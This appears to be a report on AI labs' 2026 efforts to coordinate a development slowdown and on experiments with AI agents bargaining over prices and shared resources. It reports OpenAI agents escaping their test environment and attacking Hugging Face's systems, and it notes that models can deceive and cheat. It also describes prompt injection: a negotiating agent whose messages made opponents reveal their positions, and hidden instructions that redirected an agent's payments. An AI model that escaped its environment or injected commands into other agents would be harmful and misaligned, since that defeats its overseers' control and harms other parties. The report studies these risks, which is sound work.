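The two labs in each deal split the gain equally, so it helps a small lab more in proportion to its size. But neither lab has to slow down in return. Kapelko relies instead on the fund to make safety research catch up before the labs reach the point where each would launch a dangerous system for fear of being second. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the time it takes to catch up by a factor of only about 1.4.

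The plan can also backfire if the funded research makes AI more capable as well as safer, as work on understanding models might. If this overlap between safety and capability is too large, no number of deals lets safety catch up in time. In the stricter version of Kapelko's model, any overlap at all makes a very large number of deals counterproductive. Kapelko proposes that the broker measure the overlap and fund only projects below a set limit, but concedes that some overlap is unavoidable with current methods.

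## The 2026 attempt to form a slowdown coalition of AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of four leading labs said publicly that the industry should slow down. By early December their companies had agreed to audits and regular meetings but had announced no joint limit on the pace of development. None of them appears to have offered to compensate a lab that would lose from a slowdown.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

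In July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help create "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. That could matter a lot if each lab will hold back only when it expects the others to, as in some formal models of pacing. However, the signatures did not commit any company to anything.

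The same month, the OpenAI agents that had set up their own message board also escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them, and its work on a next-generation model. OpenAI did this for its own reasons and did not ask its rivals to do anything.

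Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the incident as one of his two reasons for a wider slowdown when he published the essay on 12 September. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He didn't ask labs to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

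1. Embedded evaluators: each lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever the other labs did.
2. Democratic coordination: labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

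A slowdown coalition of companies belongs to the second step. Holland & Knight explains that the coalition could use checkpoints, at which a model that reached a certain capability, such as breaking into software unaided, would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer could develop it further. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI. He expected some of this to require government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules.

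*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours. Labs that endorse different variations may still disagree about every limit that would require them to give something up.

Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, so the talks began before Amodei's public appeal. They appear to be about cooperating on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

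President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the Chinese state newspaper China Daily objected that the labs had written the membership rules before announcing who was invited.

Two weeks later Trump nevertheless signed an agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. They also promised to meet regularly to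 set standards.

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). It also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The outside audits should make it easier to see which labs have kept the promise, but a lab can pass them all while developing as fast as it likes.

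In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to legislation, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what Amodei called first steps towards following the other elements voluntarily. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

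Of these events, only the accord was an agreement among the companies, and it doesn't cover the speed of AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave endorsements, the three labs held discussions, and Anthropic made its promise about evaluators on its own. No lab had publicly accepted a limit on its own development in return for a limit on a rival's, which a slowdown coalition would require.

### Members and outsiders

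Different groups of companies have taken part in these efforts. The last column of the table shows which companies Just Security lists as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which labs already share some safety information.

| Company | Head backed a slowdown in September | Three-lab safety talks | White House accord | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
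| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Meta | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | – | – | Yes | – |
| Amazon and Microsoft | – | – | – | Yes |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the most likely founders, since they appear in every column and are also planning a joint standards body. SpaceXAI's absence would be important, because a slowdown among the other three would let it gain on them without giving anything up. It has endorsed the idea but is not part of the talks or the forum.

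Startups and Chinese developers appear in none of the columns. If the members held back, these outsiders would gain time and perhaps customers, which is the usual reason such coalitions stay small. Amodei's plan partly addresses this problem for China. He wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so that Chinese labs would lack the chips to make full use of the extra time. Nobody can say in advance whether the controls would hurt Chinese developers more than a slowdown would help them. China Daily's reaction suggests that the combination looks more like containment than an invitation to cooperate. The American and Chinese governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to agree on than a common pace of development.

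### Who would gain at the present ranking

The labs have not published what they expect from a race or a slowdown, so any account of their bargaining positions is inference. Each lab's fallback is to keep racing. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the strongest public models in the autumn of 2026, racing means high revenue and a danger that everyone shares. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can draw on large businesses outside AI, so they can probably wait longer for good terms.

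Amodei's warnings may have weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. A party that expects a heavy loss if talks fail usually has to accept worse terms, and he has told his rivals in detail how bad he thinks a race could be. He may have had little choice, because a lab is unlikely to persuade others to slow down if it plays down the danger.

Nvidia signed the accord, but its interest in a slowdown differs from the labs' because it sells them chips, and limits on training would probably reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September that market forces were enough to make companies careful, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

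A slowdown's effect on the labs' ranking would depend on its rule. Suppose the leader's capability measures 100 and a follower's 90, and each gains 2 points a month when it races. The labs could halve everyone's speed or set a checkpoint at 105, which a lab may pass only after six months of safety work on a model at that level.

| Rule | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
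| No agreement | 124 | 114 | 10 |
| Everyone at half speed | 112 | 102 | 10 |
| Checkpoint, each lab does its own safety work | 112 | 105 | 7 |
| Checkpoint, leader shares its safety work | 112 | 112 | 0 |

All three restraints leave the leader at 112, but the follower can end up anywhere from 102 to 112. Halving the speed doubles the lead in time from five months to ten, because the follower takes twice as long to cover the 10 points. The checkpoint stops the leader after two and a half months, while the follower keeps going until it reaches the same point. If the leader then shares what it has learned, both can continue together, eliminating the lead.

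Given the current ranking, Anthropic and OpenAI would gain most from a common speed limit, while the labs behind them should prefer checkpoints with shared safety methods. The other limits Amodei listed would also favour some labs over others. A cap on training compute would hurt a lab whose main strength is its hardware, and a limit on using AI to improve AI would hurt the lab that has automated the most research.

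Nobody appears to have proposed how to divide the gains, whether in money, knowledge or a share of profits. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reassures the leading lab, but a lab that hopes to overtake it would see preserving that advantage as the main objection to the plan. Keeping the current ranking is itself a way of dividing the gains, and it gives the challenger little beyond a lower risk of disaster.

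In November Amodei added that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. If that is true, it might accept a rule that made it give up its lead again. Its rivals would learn more from which rule it supported than from this account of its past.

### The case for a joint slowdown and the criticisms

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. The reason for slowing down jointly, given in the employees' statement, is that a lab that slows alone loses ground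 to the rest.

Critics doubt that the companies should be the ones to organise this. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) compared their requests for an exemption from antitrust law to "moat digging", meaning that an exemption would keep challengers out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports the same worry among lawmakers and some smaller technology companies. The Washington Monthly's summary of the article by Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calls the request "a ruse". The half-speed example partly supports these critics, because slowing to half speed would lengthen the leader's head start. The leaders could still be sincere, since a lab can fear a disaster and also profit from the remedy. Lehane replied that companies in other industries, such as airlines, have often helped one another with safety.

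Another complaint is the cost of compliance. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected that its low threshold for calling a system "frontier" could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm startups. An audit or a resident team of evaluators takes a far larger share of a small developer's income than of Anthropic's. A higher threshold would spare most startups but miss any small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

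Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. It would have let the government block a model only through a federal court, and only if the model posed a foreseeable and immediate risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and clarify the approach to blocking models, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). He said the aim was to balance effective control against the risk of excessive restrictions on developers.

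Cimino also said the draft left out some of the pacing ideas because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to put them into policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a company reveals what it would settle for when it circulates a bill, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for a weaker law.

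Amodei largely agrees with his critics about self-regulation. In passages of the November essay that thezvi quotes, he wrote that nobody should regard self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also responded to the worry that China would catch up, arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. This argument may reassure Americans who fear losing the race, but it does not address the Chinese complaint about exclusion.

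### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret as covering only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight explains that some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include price fixing, dividing up markets and bare agreements to restrict output. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

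A court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output under antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing to produce better models more slowly. If the court saw the agreement as nothing more than that, the safety motive would be unlikely to make it legal. Labs would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable, but that arrangement would not require any of them to slow down.

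Even the rule of reason might not help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe work. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this case may prevent courts from weighing greater safety against lost competition.

In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, filed on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Stan reports that they seek an injunction and triple damages, and that they do not allege the companies' safety concerns are fake.

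The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes and rely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. Much of the case will depend on whether the rivals agreed to Amodei's proposal or only endorsed it. The companies can plausibly answer that they agreed on nothing, because their public statements named no speed, date or penalty. No court appears to have ruled by early December.

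The case points to a conflict between the law and the theory of self-enforcing agreements. Without a court to enforce a slowdown, each lab has to be confident that the others will slow down too. The labs can build that confidence by telling one another what they will do and how they will respond to cheating, but the more clearly they do this, the more it looks like an illegal agreement.

### The disputed waiver

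The labs disagree about whether they need a waiver, partly because they are talking about different activities. Lehane saw no need for one, but was speaking of the safety talks already under way. Amodei wanted one for "certain kinds of safety conversations", and he wants labs to discuss limits on the rate of progress, among other things. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

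Antitrust officials mostly see no need for an antitrust exemption for AI companies that collaborate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their views. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. In 2014 the department and the FTC issued a joint statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking the law, and a similar statement could cover sharing information about dangerous model behaviour. It would be less likely to cover release dates, training budgets or the speed of development, because companies compete on these. A joint slowdown therefore raises harder legal questions than a slowdown by a single company, which the law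 allows.

Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts likewise opposed a formal exemption and welcomed official guidance. Guidance tells companies how the agencies will use their discretion, and a court may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs like the four subscribers can still sue. Just Security adds that an agency often takes months to give its opinion on a particular plan, which is too slow when labs need to act together urgently.

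Congress has considered a statutory exemption for sharing information. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, before Amodei's essay. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents the bill chiefly as a defence against foreign distillation of American models. Google publicly supported the bill in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces.

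The protection is narrow. According to PolicyRisk, a company sued under antitrust law would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, and price fixing and market division would remain illegal. Representative Bob Latta's potentially wider House version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also exempt exchanges between companies that coordinate strategies to reduce AI security risks "via delaying", which comes closer to protecting a slowdown.

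Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the exemption may not be in the final text.

Lau and colleagues also describe a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate safety bill, that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. If Congress went further and set a speed limit, American labs would need no agreement with one another, and none could free-ride by staying out. Lawmakers would then have to choose between something like the half-speed rule and the checkpoint, and each lab would presumably lobby for the one that suited its place in the ranking.

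### What embedded evaluators can settle

Embedded evaluators would shorten how long a lab could cheat unnoticed. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in large banks. They would examine training methods as well as finished models, and could confirm that a lab was keeping to a limit without revealing its secrets to competitors. Each lab can admit them on its own, so this step needs no antitrust waiver. OpenAI has followed Anthropic in committing to admit them.

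Evaluators have so far had less access than employees, according to thezvi, because labs want to protect their intellectual property and find full access expensive and inconvenient. An evaluator who sees only some projects could miss the one that breaks the agreement. Anthropic's leaked draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators and would have set no common licensing standard, which could reward lenient evaluators. Cimino said the company would propose safeguards against labs choosing the least strict auditor.

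Even a perfect evaluator could not tell the labs which rule to adopt. In the example, evaluators could verify that everyone had kept to half speed and that the leader stood at 112 and the follower at 102. But a follower that would rather race than stay 10 points behind has no reason to join, even if evaluators can prove that the leader is complying. Good measurement could still make more agreements possible. For example, the leader might agree to go slower than the follower until the gap fell to 5 points, but only if both trusted somebody to measure the gap.

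## AI agents bargaining over prices and shared resources

The labs keep their payoffs secret, so outsiders can't tell how well any of them bargains. Experiments with AI agents avoid this problem because the researchers choose the payoffs. They tell each agent what a deal is worth to it and what it gets without one, let the agents exchange offers and messages, and compare the result with the best one available.

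### What the experiments measure

Suppose a selling agent's minimum price is 40, a buying agent's maximum is 60, and both get nothing if the talks fail. Neither agent knows the other's limit. Any price from 40 to 60 captures the full surplus of 20, so the price affects only how they divide it. At 58, the seller gains 18 and the buyer gains 2. Both the Nash and equal-gains rules give a price of 50, at which each gains 10.

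Researchers usually report the agreement rate, the total surplus captured and each side's share, and an agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a seller's cost is 40 and buyers will pay up to 60, a seller that holds out for 58 takes 90% of the surplus in each deal, but gains only 9 on average if it closes half its sales. A seller that always settles for 52 takes 60% of the surplus in each deal and gains 12. But aggressive bargaining can also do well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player games. The statistical agents captured the most surplus, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

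A high agreement rate can even be a bad sign. If the seller's minimum is 60 and the buyer's maximum is 40, any deal would leave at least one of them worse off, so the agents should walk away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament of five models that was designed to include such cases. Across 15,000 negotiations over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon, each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides. The agents made binding offers through a separate command, which distinguished them from other prices mentioned in messages.

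An equal split is a reasonable benchmark here, because the two sides can transfer money freely and neither gains anything without a deal. It is not quite a prediction, because neither agent knows where the midpoint is, and the procedure favoured sellers by always having them name a price first. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself and 67.7% when OpenAI's o3 did.

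### Whether stronger models get better terms

In that tournament, o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 77% as a seller and 47% as a buyer, and had the highest agreement rate in both. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among the buyers and got only 24% of the surplus, yet it closed the fewest deals.

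A strong agent can pressure a weak one into a loss. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sellers facing o3 accepted less than their minimum in 11.5% of negotiations. When o3 faced itself, neither side forced the other into such a deal.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar gap in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent, and their baseline was two DeepSeek-R1 agents bargaining with each other. Compared with that baseline, three weaker models paid 1–2% more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7–14% less when they sold to it. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive properties probably largely determine these percentages.

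Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer a budget but no valuation. A budget of 60 limits what the buyer can spend but doesn't show that the product is worth 60 to the buyer's user, so nobody can calculate a Nash division from these sales. Some budgets were also below the seller's cost. Refusal was the right outcome in those cases, which makes the study's agreement rates hard to compare with the tournament's.

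*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) shows that general capability doesn't reliably predict which agent gets the better deal. In the experiment, only the buyer knows whether demand for a product is high or low. The buyer and seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Across nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. Each company's best model captured 98.9% on average and its weakest 91%.

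Between two OpenAI models, the stronger one did take more. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. But the pattern was different when the companies' best models faced one another:

| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |

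Qwen3-Max was a better buyer than GPT-5.2 but a much worse seller. All three models did better as buyers in this experiment, whereas sellers had the advantage in the Craigslist tournament. This is probably because the buyer had the private information here, while the seller made the opening offer in the tournament. A firm that wants to know how an agent will bargain should therefore test it in the role it will play, against the agents it will meet.

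Capability had a clearer effect on whether models avoided bad contracts. At least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between mid-tier models and none of those between the best. Two models that don't reason step by step before answering accounted for nearly all the failures. The rate for GPT-4o-mini was 36%, even though it was instructed to reject such deals.

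### Theory and the drift towards equal splits

Liang and Xu also told both agents how much each of them would lose by waiting another round. Rubinstein's model predicts that the more patient side gets more. The split shifted in that direction, but by less than predicted. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's predicted share of the surplus was about 13%, but it got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, its predicted share was about 91%, but it got 71%. People in laboratory experiments also make too little use of a strong position.

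The models were probably trained on a great deal of bargaining theory, but memory of it is not enough to explain how they bargained, because they departed from it in several ways. In theory, a seller should design its opening offer so that buyers with high and low demand respond differently. Most sellers instead proposed about 60 units, halfway between the average demand of the two types. The agents also took 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with a theoretical 1.25. Some high-demand buyers pretended that demand was low, as the theory predicts, but they did this least when, according to the theory, they had the most reason to.

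Newer models may be less inclined to split things evenly, since the buyers in Yao and colleagues' hold-up experiment offered sellers almost nothing. But that game was much simpler than Liang and Xu's, and it is a textbook example, where remembering the answer would help most. A better test of whether an agent has worked out the answer would change the story and the payoffs but keep the strategic problem the same.

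### A market with real goods

In December 2025 Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude first interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent for each employee then bargained on Slack with a budget of $100, and the employees could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

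Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one version was binding. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, for the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Together, these differences equal about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

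These figures compare prices, not shares of a known surplus. They also cover only completed sales, so they could overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding keen buyers. But Opus users completed about two more deals each, so Opus probably didn't get its better prices by driving customers away.

The employees showed little sign of noticing the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. That is plausible, since a seller who gets $38 for a bike never sees the $65 that another agent would have got. But 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus.

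### Tone, instructions and patience

*Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a competition between AI agents that differed only in their instructions. In the first version, 253 participants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The rental and job negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues they cared less about.

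Agents with warm, sympathetic instructions reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, this earned them more points overall, but they earned fewer points per completed deal than colder agents. Dominant agents earned more per completed deal. A later version with over 180,000 negotiations links warmth to better results on every main measure, according to its revised abstract, so warm agents' lower points per deal in the first version may not be a general result.

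One agent, called The Art of the Deal, had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal, and it did well. This fits with the failure of the accommodating buyer in the Craigslist tournament, because an agent can be pleasant without conceding much on price.

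Another entry, Inject+Voss, sent messages containing commands that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. It claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. The overall winner planned its limits and priorities before each negotiation and hid the plan from its opponents. It reached agreement 81% of the time and was in the top 7% for the value it claimed.

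The competition shows which prompts did well but is weaker evidence on why. The researchers scored the prompts for warmth after people had written them, and the warm ones may have been better in other ways. GPT-4o-mini also often ended up in loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment, and a model that is easily misled may also be easily swayed by warmth.

In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, also found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the competition, where everyone had the same model and only the prompts could make a difference.

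Instructions can have a large effect when they change the agent's goal. Liang and Xu's experimental settings explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, but the patience figures in the prompts accounted for 90% of that explained variation. A firm could tell its agent to bargain as if delay didn't matter, even if the firm was in a hurry. Both agents in the experiment took the stated figures as facts, but a real opponent would have good reason to doubt them.

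### An agent's score and its user's interest

An agent can close a deal within its user's budget and still serve the user badly. In simulated sales by Zhu and colleagues, buying agents with larger budgets settled for smaller discounts on the same products. The highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Some buying agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the listed retail price. They stayed within budget, but their users had also asked for the lowest possible price.

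Training can make this worse if it rewards the wrong result. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored the number of deals but lost some of the gain in share. The researchers blame that loss on a reward that didn't distinguish between walking away sensibly and accepting a bad offer.

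A choice of sellers should protect a buyer, because each rival seller is an outside option. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular meal from a restaurant with live music. If meals like that cost $11 on average, the right one was worth $22 to the customer in the simulation. A customer who paid $11 therefore gained $11 if the meal was right and lost $11 if it was wrong.

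When the search tool showed each customer the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible gain for customers. This measure excludes the businesses' profits, so it isn't the total surplus. With a more realistic search tool, giving the agents 100 results instead of three reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

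One cause may be that the agents hardly compared offers. They accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer loses most of the protection competition should provide, and a business can gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its price. Some agents were also easy to deceive. False instructions hidden in a business's description could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to that business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick.

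Even an agent that bargains perfectly needs to know what its user wants. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and their agents tried to predict the rankings from a five-minute chat. The agents put 61% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic found that the market's shortfall came mostly from this missing information and less from how the agents traded. Scoring an agent by the preferences in its prompt would not show whether those preferences match what the user wants.

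### Fisheries, pastures and pollution

Agents that share a renewable resource can destroy it, whereas two agents that fail to agree on a price leave the product unchanged. In 2024 *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced GovSim, a set of three games in which agents share a lake, share a pasture, or own factories that pollute. The pasture covers 100 hectares. Each sheep eats one hectare of grass a month, and the remaining grass then doubles, up to 100 hectares. The factory owners must balance production against pollution.

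The fishery works the same way. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully and each can catch 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left. Even one agent taking too much can deplete the lake. If one takes 20 tons in the first month and everyone otherwise takes 10, the lake starts the next three months with 80, 60 and 20 tons, so in the fourth month it can't supply the 50 tons the agents try to take.

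*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews this research and notes that most of the early groups failed to preserve the resource. One remedy was to tell the agents how much they could collectively take before the stock would shrink. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) tested this prompt again. The prompt helps with the arithmetic, but it also gives the agents the limit they would otherwise have to discover and agree on.

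More recent agents can find the limit themselves. In a fishery example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), each of the five agents took 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it. The method prompts each agent to consider whether the others have the same role and want the same resource. One agent recalled a similar problem and referred to the logistic growth model, a standard textbook account of how populations grow. With the agent's values, that model would allow a total catch of only 25 tons a month, half of what the game allows, but the agent still took the right amount for the game.

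However, stronger reasoning doesn't guarantee restraint. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

### Bargaining over quotas

Five agents that each take 10 tons have preserved the lake, but they may not have bargained. Because the agents are identical, the equal split, the equal-gains division and the Nash division all give each agent 10 tons. We can't tell from this result which rule they would follow if they disagreed, or whether they could agree on one.

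Sharing a lake would become a bargaining problem if the agents had unequal needs. Suppose one agent needs 14 tons a month to survive and the other four need 8 each. Together they need 46 of the 50 tons the lake can provide each month. If everyone takes 10, the lake stays healthy but the first agent dies. Dividing the spare 4 tons equally would give the first agent 14.8 and the others 8.8. The others would have to accept less than an equal share, and avoiding overuse gives them no reason to, because equal shares also keep the lake healthy.

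The agents also have to bargain over how to repair damage. After one agent has taken 20 tons, the lake recovers to only 80. If that agent then takes nothing and the other four continue to take 10 each, the lake stays at 80. To bring it back to 100 in a month, the group must limit its total catch to 30 tons, so at least some of the other four have to cut back too. They could each take 7.5 while the offender takes nothing, or all five could take 6. Both plans restore the lake, but the offender will prefer the second.

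*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents negotiate over rules of this kind. Five agents choose their catches, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for taking too much, transfer fish from one agent to another or expel a member. In one setting the lake can only just support all five agents, and in the harshest, fishing alone can't support them all. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. They voiced ethical concerns throughout, and the experimenters could make them more or less willing to sacrifice someone. An agent's ability to write a workable agreement is therefore poor evidence that the group will adopt it.

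Unlike fish, computing power doesn't replenish itself when some is left unused. In the negotiation over 200 GPUs that Juneja and colleagues studied, every extra chip for the language team left one fewer for the others. Taking less could leave chips idle without settling who should have them. The coding agents in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, however, could trade turns on their shared machine, so an agent with a distant deadline could offer its turn to one with an urgent job.

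It would be hard to tell whether either group reached a Nash or equal-gains division without knowing how much each agent values an extra chip or meeting a deadline. The credits the coding agents bid with don't reliably measure this, because an agent that has finished its work may have no use for its leftover credits.

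## AI agents choosing coalition partners

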